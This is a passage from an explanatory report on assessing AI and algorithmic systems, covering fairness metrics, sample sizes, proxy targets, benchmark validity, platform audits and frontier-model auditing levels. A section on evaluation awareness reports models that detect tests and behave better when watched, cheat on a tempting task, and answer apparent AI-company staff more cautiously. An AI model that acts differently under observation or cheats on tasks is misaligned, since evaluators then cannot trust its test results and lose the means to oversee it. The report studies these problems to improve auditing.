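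Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models. The company used a fixed cut-off of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers checked each model for differences by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group, but the median didn't. The two methods disagreed in one other comparison and agreed in the remaining 16. For this company, the median was usually an adequate substitute but would have hidden some bias.

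The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' study. They propose two alternative measures. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would detect the problem in the example with the two bell curves. However, unless the auditor has information about which cut-offs are likely, both count a cut-off that no employer would use as much as a common one. An auditor who knows the employer's real cut-off can use that instead. For a vendor with many customers, a graph of the ratio at each cut-off would let every employer look up the ratio at its own cut-off.

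### How many people, or how many trials

Even with complete data and the right cut-off, a difference between groups may be due to chance. Auditors can work out in advance how many people they need, using the formulas that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapted from medical statistics. For two groups of equal size with selection rates r₁ and r₂, the number needed in each group is:

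n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). For selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group.

With only 100 men and 100 women, as in the hiring example, the test's power is about 30%, so an auditor would miss a real difference of this size about 70% of the time. The auditor could report in good faith that there was no statistically significant evidence of bias. Singh and colleagues suggest that an auditor who wants to conclude that a tool is fair should reverse the test, so that the tool counts as unfair until the data show otherwise.

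The required sample size grows quickly in more demanding audits. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 0.05 and wants to show that the true gap of 0.10 exceeds it needs about 1,540 people in each group. Comparing error rates takes more data than comparing selection rates, because only some applicants count towards each error rate. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, comparing how often it correctly identified high earners in each group took around 1.6 times as many people.

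Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and overall selection rates. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants but rejects all four members of a group. The probability of this by chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The federal guidelines suggest considering results over a longer period, or from similar use elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable. This seems better than New York's test data because it still uses results from real people.

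A similar problem arises when an assessor wants to show that something harmful almost never happens. Medical researchers use the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains for drug trials. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate, *p*, is no higher than 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

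The same arithmetic applies to a language model. An assessor who sends it 1,000 dangerous requests and sees no harmful answers can only rule out a failure rate above 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs to send 30,000 such requests and see no harmful answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million such requests would produce 100 harmful answers.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the assessor would notice a failure. Sending 30,000 slightly reworded versions of the same request wouldn't produce independent trials. The rule also applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. An assessor who wanted the same assurance about requests in Spanish would need 30,000 trials in Spanish.

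### When measures of fairness conflict

Auditors with plenty of good data can still reach opposite conclusions because they define fairness differently. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

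Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Four quantities are involved:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of a group that reoffends.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of people who reoffend whom the tool had labelled low-risk.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool had labelled high-risk.

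For any group, they satisfy the equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Those whom the tool labels high-risk | 400 | 160 |
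| Everyone whom the tool labels high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as their counterparts in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates of reoffending are equal or the tool is perfectly accurate. In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A developer or its critics can therefore usually find a measure that supports their position.

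Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from this result. The conflict is unavoidable only if each measure has to be exactly equal across groups, and in practice a difference of a few percentage points may be acceptable. In theoretical work and experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on all three measures, even when base rates differed moderately.

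The COMPAS base rates illustrate their point. If both groups had a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, the false positive rates would be about 21% for Black defendants and 13% for white defendants. If the predictive values were instead 82.5% for Black defendants and 77.5% for white defendants, with false negative rates of 22.5% and 17.5%, the false positive rates would be about 17% and 15%. No measure would then differ by more than five points. Whether anyone could build a model with these error rates depends on how well the available data predict reoffending. The approach also helps less as base rates move further apart, as in the table.

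Someone still has to decide how large a difference is tolerable and which errors matter most. False positives may be the chief concern for a tool that leads to longer prison sentences, but when a tool offers tutoring to struggling students, a false negative means a student misses out on help. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about fairness measures are really about values, and that people should debate those values openly instead of through mathematics that those affected may find hard to follow.

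The base rates are also an imperfect measure of reoffending. COMPAS's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police arrest some innocent people and don't catch every offender. If police watch one group more closely, its measured base rate will rise even if its behaviour is the same. Neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's can correct for this.

### Stand-in targets and rare outcomes

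Rare outcomes make it easy to overestimate how useful a tool is. A tool might correctly identify 90% of children who are in danger and 90% of those who are not. If 1% of children are in danger, then among 10,000 children the tool will flag 90 of the 100 in danger and 990 of the 9,900 who are safe. Only 90 of the 1,080 children flagged, or about 8%, will be in danger.

Eticas found an example of this problem in its unpublished 2019–2020 audit of a Latin American child welfare model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country. The system uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children each month and suggests that local offices look into those in the top 5%.

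The developers presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. There was no direct record of this, so they considered five substitutes and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from their family. According to the auditors, they chose it because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering such a programme, sometimes because the programme is full or the agency never learns about them. A model that predicts entry into the programme directs caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases.

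Only about 3 in 1,000 children were separated. The developers reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.94, which means 94% of the time, a randomly chosen child who was later separated would score higher than a randomly chosen child who wasn't. But at the cut-off that triggers an alert, the model identified only 73% of the children who were separated. A caseworker who thought of the model as 94% accurate might worry too little about a child without an alert.

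Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of the outcome inflated the AUC. The more precise problem is that the AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so it doesn't measure how many alerts are correct. The other figures suggest that, roughly, among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated and the model would flag 5,000, including 219 of those 300. Only about 4% of alerts would therefore be for a child who was later separated. The other alerts weren't necessarily mistakes, because some of those children may have been in danger without entering the programme. These data don't show how many, because the developers measured separation rather than danger.

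The scores also rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell. Eticas had publicly warned that the system would act as a detector of poverty, and it took this pattern as confirmation. Poverty may put children at greater risk, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. Other findings strengthen the case that the model partly measured contact with the state. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Children who were citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get one. Many foreign children have no national identification number and may be missing from the records.

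The developers left out indigenous status, a sensitive variable, but the system still predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for others, and the omission made this disparity harder to monitor. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month. The developers had excluded this age group from training and testing, so the accuracy figures from their tests could not apply to it.

Eticas's published audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, raises similar questions. The auditors analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. The system's target was death in hospital, which it predicted about twice as often as it occurred. It predicted that 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women would die, while 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women did. The developers had accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer patients.

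Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the system's alarms for men were correct, compared with only 39.3% for women. Part of this gap could result from a lower death rate among young women, since a larger share of alarms are false when the outcome is rarer. A lower death rate can't easily explain why the system also missed deaths among these women disproportionately often. The auditors recommended warning staff that the system underestimated young women's risk.

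Death is also an imperfect proxy for deterioration. If a nurse responds to an alarm and saves the patient, the alarm counts as false because the patient didn't die, even though such alarms are the system's most useful.

### Do AI benchmarks measure what they name?

Assessors of general-purpose AI models often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Developers may say that a benchmark measures reasoning or safety, which are at least as hard to define as fairness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. The 29 expert reviewers recorded how each benchmark's developers had defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure.

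Most of the developers (78.2%) defined the concept, but 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the difference between scores of 90% and 92% could easily be due to chance.

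Bean and colleagues explain how a benchmark score can mislead. Some benchmark developers take mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model may do well on these questions and badly on similar ones with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model that solves the problem but formats the answer wrongly may get no credit. A low score on a dangerous task could therefore reflect poor formatting rather than a lack of dangerous knowledge.

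Two experts assessed each of 46 articles in the review, and their agreement had an average kappa of 0.52, so some of the review's percentages depend on judgement. The finding that few developers use statistical tests is probably among the more reliable ones, because readers can check an article for such tests fairly easily.

In 17.1% of the benchmarks, another language model judged at least some of the answers. If a judge tends to favour long answers, running it a hundred times will produce a stable score that still rewards length, because repetition reduces random error but not systematic error. Assessors therefore need to compare the judge's verdicts with those of relevant experts. Researchers are also looking for ways to measure validity itself, the subject of *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

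### Is an imperfect number better than none?

Defenders of simple measures can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an imperfect number makes organisations behave better. A company that must publish a figure has a reason to improve it, and outsiders can question it. Even under New York's weak rules, more than half of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' study contained a ratio that would justify further investigation. Without the law, the public would probably have seen few of them.

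Galdon Clavell and Magaard offer a precedent from medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register clinical trials publicly as a condition of publication. Registrations tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded trials on heart disease, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed to this fall, and registration made existing measurements harder to manipulate rather than introducing a crude new one. Still, the fall suggests that researchers report differently when others can check their work against a public record.

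ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* is scathing about fairness measures but accepts a limited role for them as a minimum standard. For example, a developer might have to justify in writing any system whose false positive rate is more than 20% higher for one group than for others. A system would not count as fair just because it met the standard.

The argument for imperfect numbers is strongest when the figure comes from the system people use and the easiest way to improve the figure is to improve the system. Error rates in face analysis largely meet these conditions, because the auditor knows the right answers and a company generally has to make fewer mistakes to get a better result. A ratio calculated from random scores gives a company no reason to improve its tool, since the ratio would be the same for a good tool and a bad one. The impact ratio at an employer's real cut-off falls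 between these cases. It would reveal the disparity if an employer interviewed 15 of 100 men and five of 100 women, but the employer could fix the figure by interviewing ten more women chosen at random. Reporting how many qualified men and women the tool rejected would make the results much harder to fix this way, provided someone had an independent way to tell who was qualified.

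## How can a system that keeps changing, or has no fixed use, be assessed?

A valid measurement can go out of date. New York employers may rely on a bias audit for a year, but an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks", according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Why a result stops holding

An audit result can stop applying to a system, most obviously when the vendor releases a new version, such as a retrained hiring model. A company can also change a system without changing the model, for example by relaxing a filter or rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "configuration drift". If auditors record the exact version and settings they tested, readers can at least tell when the result no longer applies.

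A hiring tool's applicants can change even if its software doesn't. Suppose a tool advances 70% of applicants with work experience and 20% of those without. At the time of the audit, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have experience, so the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The employer then starts advertising at a women's college. If only 20 of the next 100 women have experience and the men's numbers stay the same, the tool advances 30 women and the ratio falls to 0.6. An auditor who only checked the code for changes would miss this drop.

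Personalised systems give different users different outputs, so there is no single output to check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that an auditor's choice of account settings or session length can change the conclusion about a platform's algorithm. A result for a simulated teenager who watches football videos may not hold for one who watches videos about dieting, so auditors need to test many kinds of account and report the results for each kind separately.

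Chance also affects the results, because most language models generate text partly at random. Suppose an assistant recommends a borderline applicant 60% of the time. If a recruiter asks twice, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An auditor who asks only once will record a yes or no and miss how much the answer depends on chance.

Finally, a system's decisions can affect the data later used to judge or retrain it. If a hiring tool rejects everyone without a degree, the employer never learns how they would have performed, and a model retrained on the employer's staff will tend to keep the same preference. The employer could reduce this effect by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and recording how they do. The Brazilian hospital system described earlier has a related problem, because an alarm that saves a patient is counted as a false alarm.

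### Yearly audits of online platforms

The DSA requires yearly audits of services whose output changes every time a user opens them. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, to see how auditors had checked three kinds of duty: explaining recommendations and giving users control over them, not using profiling to target advertisements at children, and not using sensitive personal data to target advertisements.

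The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard with roots in financial auditing. Its five main techniques are inspecting documents and samples of code, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning people, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. These techniques establish whether a control works at the time of the check. That is usually enough for a company's accounts, because a rule that two managers must approve each payment will probably work the same way tomorrow. A recommendation algorithm keeps responding to its users, so a check today is much weaker evidence of how it will work tomorrow.

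Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors' methods were highly inconsistent and that the audits covered AI in little technical depth. They also cite a study in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have been misled. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also test the platforms with simulated accounts.

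Simulation would improve audits, but it wouldn't replace the older techniques. An auditor can't use simulated accounts to find out who approves a change to the algorithm or what happens after a complaint. They also go out of date unless the auditor keeps running them. The study covers only four platforms' first audits, and later ones may be better.

### What continuous monitoring would need

Monitoring a system continuously requires a record of what it does, a rule for which changes trigger a new assessment, and someone who has to act on both. For a hiring tool, the record would include the tool's version and settings, each applicant's result, the recruiter's decision and, if applicants agree to share them, their race and sex.

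*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour that can change overnight. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and method of deployment it covers, and a material change would downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the system again. There are precedents in aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its certificate.

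Experts don't yet agree on what counts as a material change to an AI model. If every small update triggered a review, auditors would never finish, but if developers decided which updates were material, they might exclude most of them.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If an employer tests a hiring tool for bias every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even if nothing has changed. To bring the yearly risk down to 5%, the employer would have to accept a risk of only about 0.4% on each monthly test, which would make real changes harder to detect. Small employers also need longer to collect enough data. As calculated earlier, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group to reliably detect the difference between selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4. An employer that receives 32 applications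 a month from each sex would take a year to collect that many.

Monitoring works best for things that software can check directly, such as whether the vendor has changed the model, and for systems with many users. Even then, alerts are only useful if someone is required to read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor be responsible for combining the evidence and that companies warn auditors about upcoming changes. It describes current outside assessments of the most advanced models as one-off "snapshots" and says that developers frequently update their systems without giving assessors the access needed to reassess them.

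### A hiring score and a general assistant

General-purpose models add to these difficulties because their developers don't know what people will use them for. An employer might buy a tool that scores each applicant, or might paste the same applicants' résumés into a chatbot and ask for a shortlist. Both systems could do the same job, but auditing them would be very different.

| | Hiring score | General assistant used for hiring |
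|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for certain jobs | Almost any task; the employer chose hiring |
| Input | Set questions or fields | Résumés, each recruiter's own instructions, and anything the assistant looks up |
| Output | A number | Text, which may contain a ranking, a summary or advice |
| Who controls it | The vendor and the employer | The model's developer, any company that built a product on the model, and the employer |
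| What can change the result | A new version or a different cut-off | Also the wording of the request, the available tools, stored memories and filters |
| What an auditor can test | Selection rates in the employer's records | The employer's exact procedure, repeated many times |

The number of possible tests grows quickly. Suppose recruiters phrase their requests in five ways, use three combinations of tools, hire for four types of job and have access to two versions of the model. That makes 120 set-ups. Testing each one on 385 men and 385 women would require 92,400 assessments, and a sixth way of phrasing the request would add another 18,480.

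Responsibility is also divided. The developer can test whether its model treats men's and women's résumés alike, but it can't anticipate a recruiter who asks for someone who will "fit in with a young team". The employer knows what its recruiters ask but can't inspect the model. A company between the two may have added instructions that neither has seen.

Testing each part separately doesn't solve this. An assistant might ignore age when it has only a résumé, but find an applicant's date of birth once someone connects it to a search engine. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the general problem "safe components, unsafe assembly". A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of a larger system. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can keep the risk low.

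The employer can simplify the problem by choosing one version of the model, one set of instructions and one list of tools, forbidding recruiters to change them, and having that set-up audited as a hiring tool. The audit would be about as informative as one of a conventional scoring tool, as long as the developer keeps that version available. Its findings would not apply to the same model used for medical advice.

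Agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to assess. A recruiting agent might search for candidates, write to them and arrange interviews. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right will complete a 200-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. An auditor may also be unable to repeat a test exactly, because the websites and files the agent used have changed.

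### Testing a model for everything

A developer that releases a general assistant can't restrict its tests to one use, so it has to choose some tests and hope that they represent the rest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

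Tests can also become too easy. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit through testing alone. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement also drew on the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

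METR published that summary in June 2026, another on Mythos 5.1 in September, and a third on Mythos 5.2 in November. With yearly audits, two newer models would have appeared before the next audit. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had 10 business days of access.

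The third summary shows that a result can be out of date by the time it is published. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, using an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, and they were published on 9 November. METR believed the model was a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. By the time the summary was published, METR had completed a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its fuller view.

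### When a model suspects a test

An assessor also has to consider whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Models' ability to recognise that they are being evaluated has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an increase from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Suppressing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour, and artificially adding it led to less.

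Anthropic looked for the same thing in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined transcripts of automated tests with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

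cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with measuring this but objects that it gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure can't supply one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, and awareness prevented all misbehaviour in 43% of them. The rate in the remaining tests would be 0.02/0.57, or about 3.5%. If awareness made no difference to misbehaviour, the rate without it would still be 2%. The correction could also be much larger than in this example if the model recognises a test mainly when the temptation to misbehave is strongest.

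A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of telling a model about a test. Two Claude models attempted a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

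In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions.

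The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour disclosed both that there was a test and part of its purpose, which was to measure behaviour. A model may behave better than usual if it infers a test's purpose correctly, and worse if it infers the wrong one. If so, assessors can't assume that every test score is too favourable, and need to compare behaviour in each kind of test with behaviour in real use.

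Models may also answer differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes tests in which the research group Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do, so an auditor who finds no such sign in the reasoning can't conclude that the model hasn't recognised the user.

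### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests more like ordinary use. The researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying information and the model's final answer, and have a new model write a replacement. They count how often the new model does something undesirable and, after its release, compare that prediction with the rate in real use.

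Simulated conversations give the new model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests when OpenAI asked it to sort them. It also labelled almost all conversations from traditional tests as tests.

Across several models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if a behaviour's true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might have been 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 types of behaviour in GPT-5.4 in advance, which reduces the suspicion that it chose favourable comparisons afterwards. It made its other predictions retrospectively.

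OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may not reflect what people ask of a more capable model. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would take 30 million conversations without a failure. Targeted attacks on the model remain a better way to look for rare and severe failures.

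OpenAI also extended the method to agents, using 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. Because letting an unreleased agent repeat actions on live systems could be dangerous, another model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge mistook simulated records for real ones only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model more information, such as the files from the time of the original conversation, this rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing.

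Outside auditors don't have these private conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection available to outsiders, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. An auditor could get a rough estimate without the company's help, but a precise one would require access to the private conversations.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by 48 people from research groups, universities and companies (January 2026), tries to clarify how much confidence an assessment can support. It covers the most advanced general-purpose models and proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. A company might have excellent controls on its public chatbot but weak ones on an internal model with more permissions. The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short examination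 of one system to permanent verification.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, and some internal information about it | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal information, extensive documents and interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
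| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat a sample of the company's tests and then confirm that the company had followed its own release rules. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

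It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more auditing. Even so, the table clearly shows how little the lower levels can establish, a limitation that a seller would usually play down.

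METR's assessments of the Mythos models suggest that routine checks before release remain close to the lowest level, AAL-1. Ten business days is short even for that level, and METR called its work on Mythos 5.1 preliminary.

Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the proposal combines two jobs: generating facts, for instance by attacking a company's safeguards to see whether they hold, and judging whether the available facts support the company's claim that a model is safe. The jobs need different skills, and he doubts that the same organisation should necessarily do both. Separating them might help auditing keep pace, since a small group of analysts could review evidence from many specialists. But he expects companies to supply most of the facts, so the analysts would need some way to check them.

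### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI models, describes a more limited role for outsiders, in which their work complements the developer's internal checks without replacing them. It says outsiders can confirm a developer's findings by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, look for weaknesses with their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

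In this account, developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". An AAL-3 auditor, by contrast, could investigate any area of concern. The Forum has a legitimate reason for caution, because stolen model weights or a detailed description of a safeguard could help an attacker. But its members are also the companies such an auditor would investigate. Its report isn't meant to cover auditing in the broader sense, so it's better evidence of what developers now accept than of what they would refuse.

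The Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so results from different assessors are hard to compare. An outsider who repeats a developer's test may get a different result because of a small change in wording or randomness in the model's output. Document reviews show how safeguards are supposed to work at one point in time, and may miss how they perform under pressure or deteriorate later.

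### Can auditors keep up?

Some critics doubt that better procedures will be enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams, partly to verify a slowdown in AI development. A permanent presence would address the problem that an audit captures a system at only one moment, though it might affect the evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei was "extremely naive" about what the work would require. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team for even one leading developer.

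Chiodo also wants auditors to observe models without the models detecting it. Steinhardt isn't convinced that sampling real interactions would be enough, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does, partly addresses this objection because it can expose common faults before release, but those conversations won't contain new kinds of misuse.

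The critics' case is strongest against a general verdict that a model or a company is safe, and weaker against narrow conclusions. Nobody can yet test every use of a general assistant, and the two highest assurance levels didn't exist when *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed them. But an auditor can establish that one version of an assistant, given one set of instructions, selected men and women at similar rates for one kind of job. An employer can be required to stop relying on that result when the version, the instructions or the kind of job changes. Auditors could keep up with many such claims if developers announced every new version and kept the old one available long enough for someone to test its replacement.

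## Who should take part in an assessment, and at what stage?

Even a narrow audit requires information the auditor doesn't have. To test a recruiting assistant, for example, an auditor needs to find out what recruiters actually ask it to do, what the vendor has recently changed and what happened to the applicants it rejected. The people who can answer these questions seldom work together, and some of their answers are useful only if the auditor asks early enough.

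### What each party knows

For a hiring tool, the relevant knowledge might be spread out like this:

| Party | What they know that others usually don't | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool decides about | What a wrong decision costs them, and which facts about them the records get wrong | How the tool works, and whether others had the same experience |
| Frontline staff, such as recruiters | How they use the scores, and when they ignore them | What happens to rejected applicants |
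| Developers | The training data, the design choices and the known faults | How each customer uses the tool |
| Buyers | Why they want the tool, and what they would do without it | Faults the vendor hasn't disclosed |
| Regulators | Legal duties, and complaints about similar tools | Daily practice in one workplace |
| Advocates | Patterns across many people's cases | People who never ask for help |
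| Domain experts, such as occupational psychologists | What predicts good performance in a job | The limits of the software |

Many assessments draw on only one of these groups. For example, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 impact assessments that product teams at a large audio-streaming company had completed. The teams used a template of more than two dozen questions and had help from specially trained colleagues. The researchers also interviewed eight employees: engineers, product leaders and the liaisons who supported the teams.

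The teams noticed problems that an outsider would have struggled to find. One model compiled an artist's songs into a collection only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks. Other teams wrote that recommendations might be worse in countries where the company had little data, or that a fraud detector might cut off genuine subscribers. The assessments led to formal projects to improve search and recommendations, and helped some teams use less data.

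However, teams often lacked the time to run the tests they had identified, and didn't know how large a disparity should prompt them to act. Many systems also relied on data from other teams' systems, so nobody could see the whole chain. The process didn't directly engage people who might have suffered a particular harm, which Ashar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An engineer can find the minimum number of tracks in the code, but a musician is better placed to explain the effects of falling below it. The study covers only one company and its own employees, so it is good evidence of what hinders internal assessors, but not of what musicians or listeners would have added.

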